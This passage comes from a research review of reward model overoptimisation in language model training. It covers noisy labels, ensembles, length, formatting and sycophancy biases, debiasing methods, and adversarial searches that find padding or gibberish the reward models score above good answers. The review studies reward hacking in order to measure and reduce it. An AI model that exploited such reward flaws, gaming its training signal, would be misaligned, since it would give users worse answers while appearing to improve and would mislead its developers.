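Label noise makes overoptimisation worse, but overoptimisation can happen without it. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even with perfectly consistent labels. Random flips don't favour any particular kind of response. If 25% of labels are wrong, the better response still wins three comparisons out of four, so with enough data the ranking would come out the same. With limited data, each reward model fits some of the mistakes. Because all five models were trained on the same flipped labels, they may share some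 of the resulting error, which averaging can't remove.

The minimum and the variance penalty both worked, which means that much of the harmful error differed between training runs. Those differences could be noise, or they could arise because each model extrapolates in its own way. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning to maximise the plain average, the variance among the five models almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with flipped ones. Independent normal errors of constant size would not do this, because their average and variance are statistically independent, so selecting for a high average leaves the expected variance unchanged. The increase suggests that the language model had moved to responses whose scores were not determined by the training data. General growth in the size of the scores would also increase the variance, so the evidence isn't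 conclusive.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control than best-of-N. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced the fall in quality, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a KL penalty 20 times larger, which greatly reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They found that optimising a language model against one reward model does not always improve its score on another trained on the same data, as one would expect if the data leaves many scores undetermined. Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when the members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. But even these ensembles left some kinds of exploitation in place, because all their members "exhibit similar error patterns".

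Reward models share fewer errors when they are pretrained separately, so the improvement is evidence that models built on the same pretrained model inherit errors from it. The exploits that remain are evidence for C. Models can share an error because the preference data contains a misleading pattern, or because different networks extrapolate from the data in the same direction. We can't use ensembles to tell these causes apart. Still, an error is hard to attribute to chance if it recurs across pretraining runs and rewards a recognisable kind of output.

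Simulated judges may also miss errors they share with the proxy reward models. If the gold reward model rewards the same padding as the proxies, a language model can fill its answers with padding and the gold score will keep rising. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their simulation might not carry over to real settings. The near-perfect results of Coste and colleagues should therefore be read as evidence that their method removed errors on which the gold model and the proxies differ, since people might have found other errors.

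### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The proxies in these simulations had at most 3 billion parameters and came from pretrained models now several generations old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. The judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each.

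Their main result is that the peak gain in gold score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. If the relationship were exact, 500 times as much data would raise the peak gain by only 40%. The pattern also appeared when they generated noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in log M fitted about as well.

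Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which qualities are independent normal variables and comparisons reveal some of their order. Their score is the best estimate of quality given the comparisons, so its expected value equals expected quality, and a larger KL budget can't make the outcome worse. Gains stop once the budget exceeds what the data can support. The model therefore explains a ceiling on quality without exploitation, and its good fit to the peaks is not evidence about what causes quality to fall beyond them.

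Reward models still have exploitable errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper also compares eight over-optimised outputs with eight normal ones and finds clear differences in the language model's hidden states. The sample is small, and a response can differ from normal outputs without being far from the reward model's training data.

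The most useful recent evidence on prediction comes from mathematics, where correct answers can replace the gold model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 openly available reward models on 500 problems. They sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and fitted the best-of-N formula to both the true and the proxy results. They then calculated γ, the area between the two curves as a fraction of the area under the true one. A low γ was associated with good results under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

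γ measures a shortfall, which need not include a fall. In the invented best-of-N example, γ is about 1.75 over the range up to N = 60,000. With β set to zero it would still be 0.3, although quality would then rise without limit. So reward models with a high γ are poor guides for optimisation, but γ alone can't show whether noise or exploitation is responsible.

A reward model's accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly predicts γ. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the incorrect ones. Accuracy on these pairs explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one language model and 1% for another. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written step-by-step solutions, so a reward model can separate the two groups by style without checking the mathematics.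 *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the optimised language model, and that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to different performance.

Better comparisons explain much more of the variation in γ. When Kim and colleagues required a reward model to score three correct solutions above three incorrect ones, all from randomly chosen language models, the results explained 94% of the variation for the first language model and 84% for the second. Those figures probably overstate the relationship, since they rest on 14 reward models and the test used the same problems as γ. The best predictor of γ was not the best predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. One test that explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ explained 74% of the variation in performance, while another test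 explained more than 83%.

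## Longer and more heavily formatted answers

Padding and heavy formatting are the best-documented exploits, but they don't fit the claim about top scores well, because long answers and bulleted lists are common in preference datasets. Judges tend to pick them, so a reward model may have learned to overrate them from ordinary training examples.

### How much of the score was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain in score from reinforcement learning came from length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They used three preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical Stack Exchange forums, with the winner decided by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies with synthetic labels. Its losing replies came from prompts with added instructions, such as an instruction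 to be unhelpful. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and optimised a language model against it, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters.

After training, average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared average scores within each bin. If a model had learned to write better answers of the same length, scores within the bins would have risen. Such increases accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit.

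The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks because WebGPT answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length bins contained both. With a KL penalty three times as strong, answers grew only to 120 tokens and the figure was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

Length is linked much more weakly to the preference labels than to the reward models' scores. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. When the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

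Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking individual comparisons over several rounds of reward model training. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed close to zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the reward model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not that matched the label. A slight preference for longer answers in the labels can therefore dominate the scores if the reward model learns little else.

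With 19,600 comparisons, 55.7% is about 16 standard errors from an even split, so chance is not a plausible source of this bias. As a check, Singhal and colleagues tried harmlessness data and found the opposite, a correlation of about −0.3 between score and length. This is probably because refusals are short and harmless. Optimising against that reward model did not lengthen answers.

### Length as the only reward

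Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

The reward is highest when an answer is exactly L tokens long, with L set to 156 on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. Another method sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. Simulated judges built from OpenAI models compared the results with the starting model's answers. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

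| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training with length as the only reward worked about as well as training with a reward model. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers gave longer answers than training on length did, but they did worse, so these results don't support the idea that the judges simply favour long answers too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the language model reaches the target length by adding description. Removing the penalty did make results worse on WebGPT and RLCD, though hardly on Stack.

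The learned reward models' scores were still too high. They rose by 0.82 to 0.94 points on average, which corresponds to a win rate of about 70% under the Bradley-Terry model, while the judges' win rates were 58% to 63%. An overestimate of this size could come from noise as well as from bias. According to the judges, the optimised answers were still better than the starting model's.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

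In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied length along with bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the rejected ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%, respectively. When GPT-4 judged answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark, bold text appeared in 32.1% of the preferred answers and 9.3% of the rejected ones.

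Those counts could be misleading, because better language models may also use more formatting. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected 200 responses with each feature and compared them with responses lacking it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won by the response with the feature, with ties counted as half a win.

| Scorer or judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
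|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise Llama-3-8B | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |

Of the five models, ArmoRM and FsfairX are reward models that output scores, while the other three compare two answers directly. All five favour bold text, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Adding emojis to an answer almost always helps it with Skywork-Critic and usually hurts it with FsfairX. FsfairX also tends to score answers with exclamation marks lower. Emojis and exclamation marks were both slightly rarer among the preferred answers in its training data, so it may have learned these biases there.

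The percentages show the direction of a bias but not its size. If two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for bold text makes the bold one win every time. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to categorize a news headline, and GPT-4 prefers "Arts & Culture" in bold to the same words in plain type. Such a tie-breaker does no harm. In another example, two answers correctly calculate the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 ranks the more rigorous one first, but reverses the ranking when bold text and other formatting are added to the other, so the formatting outweighs a small difference in content.

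Zhang and colleagues tested how much data it takes to create such a bias. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which neither answer contained any of the features. A reward model trained on these pairs favoured lists in 51% of comparisons. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat one without. Adding about 100 of these pairs (0.14%) raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of pairs that favoured bold text raised the share of comparisons in which the model favoured bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

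The added examples all favored the list, and no other pair in the data contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, lists also lose many comparisons, so a hundred such examples would matter less. But the experiment shows that a reward model can learn to favor a feature from little evidence when the feature is rare and always appears in the preferred answer.

The 57.5% for bold text before any additions is odd, because that reward model's preference data contained no bold text. With 200 comparisons, it is only about two standard errors above 50%. But when Zhang and colleagues optimised a language model using this reward model, bold text became more common, so the bias was probably real. It may have come from the chat model they built the reward model on, which uses bold text in 54% of its AlpacaEval answers. This small part of the formatting bias does come from extrapolation beyond the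 preference data.

### An error that begins inside the training data

The best-known exploits mostly come from patterns that the reward model saw in training. This complicates the claim that top scores are unreliable because the text is unfamiliar to the model. However, optimisation can still push a learned pattern beyond the range in which it held.

Suppose that an answer's quality is its length divided by 100 up to 300 tokens, and that extra length makes no difference after that. A developer fits a straight line to answers spread evenly between 50 and 400 tokens. Least squares gives

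score = 0.3 + 0.8 · (length/100).

| Length in tokens | Score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.7 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,200 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 6.9 |

Between 50 and 400 tokens, the correlation between score and quality is 0.97. The line never ranks a worse answer above a better one in this range. Its only ranking mistake is to give different scores to answers of over 300 tokens that are equally good. A test on familiar answers would therefore find almost nothing wrong. But the error is already present at 400 tokens, where the last 100 tokens have added 0.8 points to the score and nothing to quality. At 1,200 tokens the error is nearly fourteen times as large.

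The 1,200-token answer in this example is as good as the 300-token one, so its extreme score isn't evidence of low quality. But if each point of accuracy adds one point to both quality and score, a 400-token answer can outscore a 300-token answer that is up to 0.8 points more accurate. A 1,200-token answer can outscore a 300-token answer that is up to 7.2 points more accurate, even though length accounts for a range of only 2.5 points of quality in the training data. The error already exists within the training range, but it can outweigh much more quality outside it.

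A length bias can also affect quality exactly as noise does. If length is unrelated to quality among the starting model's answers, the error it causes is independent of quality, so selecting on the score cannot make answers worse than average. But a developer can correct for a length bias more easily than for noise, because length is visible and its contribution to the score can be estimated and subtracted.

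### Whether optimised answers leave the range of the data

Singhal and colleagues give average lengths for the preference data as well as for the optimised answers.

| Dataset | Preference data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 169 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 236 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 45 | 59 | 94 |

After training, the average answer is longer than in the preference data in all three cases. It is about twice as long on RLCD but only slightly longer on Stack. But averages cannot show whether individual answers were outside the range of the data. A dataset with an average of 169 tokens may well contain many answers of 230. The experiment also cut answers off at 256 tokens when sampling them for evaluation, so no answer could have come close to the 1,200 tokens in the example.

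The training settings make WebGPT look even more like an in-distribution case. During reinforcement learning, Singhal and colleagues limited WebGPT answers to 156 tokens, which is below the average length in the preference data. So the reward model favored longer answers within a range of lengths that was common in the preference data. The limit may have cut some answers off mid-sentence, and those could have been unlike the preference data because they were incomplete, but not because of their length.

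Zhang and colleagues found that 0.37% of their starting model's answers contained bold text and 27% contained lists. After three rounds of optimisation on fresh answers, with a reward model trained on both the added bold pairs and the added list pairs, those shares rose to 26.9% for bold text and 55.6% for lists. The added bold pairs equalled only 0.7% of the base dataset's size, so the optimised model used bold text far more often than the reward model's training data did.

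However, a feature can become much more common without making any single answer unfamiliar. An answer with two bold phrases is as ordinary as before. The change can also happen even if the reward model is right. By the formula for the optimal model, with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.46 points is enough to raise the share of bold answers from 0.37% to 26.9%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that bonus means a judge would choose the bold version 61% of the time, which could accurately reflect a mild preference.

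Showing that the top-scoring answers were out-of-distribution would require counting how many optimised answers are longer, or have more bold phrases and list items, than nearly all answers in the preference data. Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report this count, so their results show only that the bias exists and is amplified.

### Reward models and judges in 2025

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested newer systems on five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the results back into ordinary answers, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

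Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, gave the longer version a higher score in 60.1% of pairs and the version with a list a higher score in 89.5%. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance.

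Length was not the worst problem in these reward models. The 60.1% is much closer to an even split than the older correlations between score and length would suggest, though the two tests measure different things. Some of the biases appear to come from the Skywork data. In 2,500 training pairs, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people favoured jargon less when it was the only difference between answers than when it appeared in natural answers. This is expected of a spurious feature, since jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary text and the reward model rewards the jargon itself.

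Language models used directly as judges had similar faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, preferred sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed from people's. A developer who replaces a reward model with such a judge, or uses one to check whether optimisation has gone wrong, may therefore miss some of the same exploits.

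These tests used rewritten answers and did not involve optimising a language model. They identify errors that optimisation could exploit, and they measure how often the exaggerated version scores higher, but not by how much.

Narrowing the gap in style between correct and incorrect answers also made mathematics tests of reward models more informative. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step. When randomly chosen language models supplied the incorrect answers, reward model accuracy explained 25% of the variation in γ for one language model with the original solutions and 82% with the rewritten ones. For a second language model, the figure rose from 22% to 60%.

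### When length and structure improve an answer

Some of what looks like exploitation is improvement. The clearest evidence is Singhal and colleagues' length reward, a crude incentive to write more that, combined with a KL penalty, produced answers the simulated judges preferred. One of their examples asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The starting model answers "paper cups and plastic cups". After training against the learned reward model, it correctly answers iron nails and aluminium nails, then adds over a hundred words about glass, cups, salt and sand. The longer answer would deserve a reward, even if much of the length is padding.

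The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly favoured lists, but so did the human judges, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. If true quality is what people prefer, most of the models' 89.5% preference for lists is not an error. However, the judges were paid participants in short studies, and the questions were only one sentence long. A list is easy to take in quickly, and its advantage might shrink for a reader who needed to follow an argument.

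Tests with known correct answers can measure a model's performance without relying on anyone's taste in formatting. Over three rounds of training, Zhang and colleagues' model went from using bold text in 0.37% of its answers to 26.9%. Over the same rounds, its score rose from 76.9% to 80.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 30.0% to 30.7% on the harder MATH problems, while its score on a programming test fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%, though formatting may account for part of that increase because GPT-4 is the judge. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the model was worse after the three rounds than before them.

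However, much of the extra length was unnecessary on at least one dataset. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Stack data in which longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The language model optimised against it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, and simulated judges preferred them 57% of the time to the 257-token answers from standard training.

### How far debiasing works

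Balancing preference data by length does not always remove a reward model's length bias. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs from each dataset until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On Stack, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.55 to −0.09, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so the original reward model had apparently learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, which shows that a reward model can still learn length through some other regularity in the balanced data.

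A less direct method did better on accuracy. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which an answer to the prompt was preferred over a good answer to a different prompt. These pairs teach the reward model to attend to the prompt, without targeting length. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy on any dataset. However, Stack was the only dataset on which the judges preferred the results after reinforcement learning to those of standard training.

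Interventions during reinforcement learning were less successful. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled scores and leaving out long answers. The proxy score was always lower than with standard training, and several runs with length penalties or omitted answers failed to raise it at all. In every run that did raise it, answers still got longer.

*ODIN* (2024) splits the reward model's score into two outputs, one for length and one for content quality, and uses only the quality output in reinforcement learning. This gave a better trade-off between answer quality and verbosity under two reinforcement learning algorithms. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to formatting and reported better results on reasoning tasks.

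Removing the effect of length from a score also removes information about quality when the two are correlated. In the invented example, quality and length have a correlation of 0.97 in the training range, so a score uncorrelated with length could capture at most about 5% of the variation in quality. It would avoid overrating the 1,200-token answer, but it would also fail to reflect that 200 tokens are better than 50. Ideally, the score would include the effect of length only up to 300 tokens, but this requires knowing where the benefit stops.

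Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs that mark the features as undesirable. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original winner. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. On average, it fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. The increases would be expected, because the training penalised two features that the reward models had not been overrating. The models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often.

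Removing known biases can also leave others in place. In Zhang and colleagues' more detailed tests, OffsetBias, a reward model trained on data meant to counter several biases, still favoured bold text in 77.5% of comparisons and lists in 84%.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find the responsible features automatically. They infer a reward function from the differences between a language model's answers before and after RLHF, then split its score into contributions from many learned features. They flag features that contribute an unusual amount to the score on a small set of known exploits, and ignore or penalise those features in further training. They test three kinds of exploitation, including excessive length, and report that the method reduces exploitation while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level.

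Beigi and colleagues compared their detector with a simpler one that flags outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They rated each by the chance that it ranks an exploit above an ordinary output, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The proxy score achieved 0.58 to 0.79, and their features achieved 0.86 to 0.91. In these tests, a high score was some evidence of exploitation, but much weaker evidence than knowing which features had produced it. However, the features have to be identified from examples of the exploit, so the method helps less with exploits that nobody has noticed yet.

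## Text found by training a model to fool the reward model

Researchers can look for new exploits without waiting for ordinary training to produce them. They train a language model to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly, which they call an adversarial attack. A successful attack proves that such answers exist. It also helps test whether the highest scores can signal exploitation, because researchers can compare the attack's output with text that is merely strange.

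### Answers on which two reward models disagree

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three reward models that performed well on RewardBench: a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, Llama-Nemotron with 70 billion and Nemotron with 340 billion. For each target, they used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, giving the highest reward to responses that the target scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. People would probably also dislike a response that the second model scored so low, so the search did not need human judges.

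Four annotators then compared pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counts as successful if the target gives the higher score to the response that the annotators consider worse. The table also shows two other methods: replacing words with synonyms, and running ordinary reinforcement learning for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Target | Attack | Prolonged ordinary training | Synonyms | Text found by the attack |
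|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 13% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% | 18% | No punctuation |

The annotators judged only about 50 samples per method, so the difference between 83% and 79% means little, but the gap between the attack and the other methods is far too large to be chance. Language models were less dependable judges. Llama 405B, which had to choose the same answer regardless of the order in which the two were shown, counted only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful, while people counted 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial text may fool language model judges too.

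The attacks found a different weakness in each target and mostly failed on the others. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Part of the reason is that Llama-Nemotron was the second reward model in the attacks on the other two targets, so those attacks searched for text that Llama-Nemotron scores low. For the same reason, the method misses any error that both reward models share, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

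A response also only had to score above the starting model's average for that prompt, so the search did not aim for the target's highest scores. In a simulated version of the experiment, the target's scores for adversarial responses were similar to those for ordinary ones. The attacks therefore show a serious fault, that terrible text can score like a decent answer, but they don't show what kind of text scores highest.

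The poor quality of these responses also doesn't rule out independent error. The proof that independent error can't make selected answers worse than average assumes selection on the proxy score alone, but these responses were also selected for low scores from the second reward model. Suppose that quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.8, and that each reward model adds its own normal error with a variance of 0.2. A response that scores 0.5 with the target reward model and −1.5 with the second then has an expected quality of −0.44, even though the two scores differ only because of noise.

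The simulated version, in which Llama-Nemotron was the gold reward model and both proxies had 8 billion parameters, gives better evidence that the errors are not just noise. The attack worked on new test prompts as well as on those used in training, and errors without any pattern would not have carried over. Bukharin and colleagues counted a response as a success only if the target's score was above average and the gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. (They describe this as the bottom 5%, but for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%.) They kept the most promising of four attempts for each test prompt, and every response they kept met this criterion.

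The two proxies were trained on the same preference data and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the examples. The attack found responses that one proxy scored above average and the other scored very low, so the preference data can't have determined both scores. This disagreement is more direct evidence of extrapolation than the odd appearance of the text, although the search would have favoured any response on which the two proxies happened to differ.

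### Disagreement as a sign of quality

Bukharin and colleagues used the simulated experiment to test whether disagreement between reward models is related to quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses from the starting model and −0.70 among the adversarial responses. They conclude that disagreement is informative when it is high but hardly distinguishes good responses from bad ones when it is low. Penalising it throughout training, as some ensemble methods do, may therefore add noise to the scores of ordinary responses.

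These figures need careful reading because Bukharin and colleagues use the same symbol for both the ordinary spread between the scores and the difference r₁ − λr₂. Here r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second reward model's score and λ is usually greater than 1. This difference is large when r₂ is low, even if r₁ is also fairly low.

The correlation with quality depends on λ. If each score is quality plus an independent error, then at λ = 1 quality cancels out of r₁ − r₂, and the correlation is zero. At λ = 5, with the variances used above, it would be about −0.84 even among ordinary responses. The reported −0.05 therefore suggests either that λ was close to 1 for this measurement or that the reward models hardly tracked quality among ordinary responses.

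If the target reward model gives most of the adversarial responses similar scores, differences in r₁ − λr₂ mainly reflect the second reward model's scores. The correlation of −0.70 then mostly shows that the second model ranked these responses much as the gold model did. Disagreement was a sign of low quality here because the attack had selected for responses that the target scored wrongly and the second model scored roughly correctly.

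Searching for disagreement between the two reward models was also a poor way to find bad responses. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two scores equal weight in the search, only 16% of the resulting responses met the strict criterion, compared with 93% when the second reward model's low score counted for more. Two reward models can disagree strongly about a response because one gives it a good score and the other an excellent one.

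### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched only for high scores and did not use a second reward model. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model based on Llama, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, but replaced its tokens with others before the target scored the text. The target therefore scored gibberish, and the language model learned which gibberish scored well. They tried two substitution methods, called A and B here, and repeated the experiment with a related reward model based on Qwen.

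For each of 100 prompts, they scored eight responses of each kind and one answer from GPT-5. The table gives mean scores and, in brackets, the share of responses that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based target | Qwen-based target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| Optimised gibberish, A | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
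| Optimised gibberish, B | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The optimised response repeats programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story, which is clearly better, scored 30.63.

On the Llama-based target, gibberish B scores an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of that size means that a judge would prefer the gibberish about 260 billion times for every time they preferred GPT-5's answer, a ratio that no preference dataset could support.

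This experiment supports the claim about top scores much more directly than the disagreement experiment does. The best-scoring text is unlike anything in a normal preference dataset, its score is plainly wrong, and it ranks far above good answers. But the experiment doesn't show quality falling under optimisation, because the text was gibberish from the start. Before training, responses with substitution B averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based target, and only about 1% outscored GPT-5's answers. Training raised the average by 62 points, but the text was still gibberish. Noise is an implausible explanation because the results were so consistent. All 800 responses beat GPT-5's answers, and the eight scores for each prompt spanned less than two points on average.

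High scores also depended on nearly the whole response. Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut responses with substitution A to different lengths and scored the pieces. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and the average stayed below GPT-5's for pieces of up to 1,792 tokens. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to above 30. They take this as a sign that the score depends on sequence length. But cutting a response also changes its last token, whose hidden state usually determines the score, so the jump could come from something in the final 256 tokens rather than length.

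### Why strangeness alone doesn't earn a high score

Random tokens are at least as unlike human writing as the optimised gibberish, yet they score about 21 points below GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based target. Text put through substitution B without optimisation scores even lower. So when a reward model extrapolates to nonsense, it typically gives low scores, as it should. The optimised gibberish comes from rare regions where the extrapolated scores are far too high.

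Sampling more random text would not have found those regions. For each prompt, the highest and lowest scores among eight random strings differed by 1.8 points on average. If the scores are roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.64, which puts a score of 43.78 more than 70 standard deviations above the mean. So nearly normal scores for random tokens, which Kwa and colleagues also found, are little evidence about what an optimiser can find.

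Other controls gave similar results. In the simulated experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, rewriting answers in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose never produced a successful attack, and neither did using an answer to a different prompt. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that inserting unrelated sentences into good answers raised the score only 2.3% of the time. But when they searched for small edits that would raise a rejected answer's score, the edited answer scored above the preferred one in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the kind of edit.

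A very high score on unfamiliar text is suspicious when the text was found by searching for high scores. Unfamiliarity alone is not a reason to expect a score to be too high. If anything, these controls suggest the opposite for nonsense that nobody has optimised. The claim that top scores go to out-of-distribution text therefore applies to outputs reached by optimisation. The same score on a strange answer that a person happened to write would be weaker evidence of exploitation.

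A related method gives some idea of how exploits depend on distance from ordinary text. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a reward model's own scores to guide a language model, one token at a time, towards answers that the reward model scores incorrectly. They looked for errors in both directions, such as harmless answers with low scores and harmful answers with high ones. To keep the text readable, they chose each token from the language model's five most likely options.

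When Pathmanathan and Huang allowed ten or more candidates per token, they found more bad answers with falsely high scores, but the text became less readable. This fits the idea that such errors are more common in text that is less like ordinary writing. However, allowing more candidates also makes the search more powerful, so the result doesn't show whether the unusual text or the stronger search caused the increase.

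They also found that random changes to rejected answers produced falsely high scores about as well as their guided search. This test was much easier than the random-text control, so the two results don't conflict. A changed answer only had to outscore the preferred answer in its pair, and the two original scores could be close together. One misspelled answer about stealing personal data scored 6.03, compared with 2.84 for the original rejected answer and 3.38 for the preferred one. A gain of just over half a point would have reversed that ranking. Small random changes can reverse a close comparison, but the scores they produce are far below those of the optimised gibberish.

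Errors that make a score too low matter less for optimisation, because they never show up among the top scores. In one of the paper's examples, a garbled but harmless refusal to help with a prank scored −3.56, while a suggestion to put glitter in someone's shampoo scored 3.23. The refusal's score is too low if the reward model is supposed to favour harmless answers.

### Whether ordinary training finds these exploits

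A successful attack shows that an exploit exists, but ordinary training might not find it. The prolonged training runs in the disagreement experiment are better evidence of whether it would. In comparisons from those runs, people considered the higher-scoring response worse only 18% to 24% of the time, which is about the rate that a reward model agreeing with people on four pairs out of five would produce on ordinary pairs. In the simulated experiment, the rate was about 8%, and at most 3% of responses met the strict criterion.

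Bukharin and colleagues found that many responses from these runs were good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting, and were not necessarily worse than the starting model's responses. This is strong evidence against treating every high score as exploitation, since the answers were often fine even though the language models had trained for three times as long as was useful and their responses had features that the reward model presumably overrated. Longer training with a weak KL penalty might well have produced the sort of text that Stiennon and colleagues got at a KL divergence of 250, but developers have reasons to stop before then.

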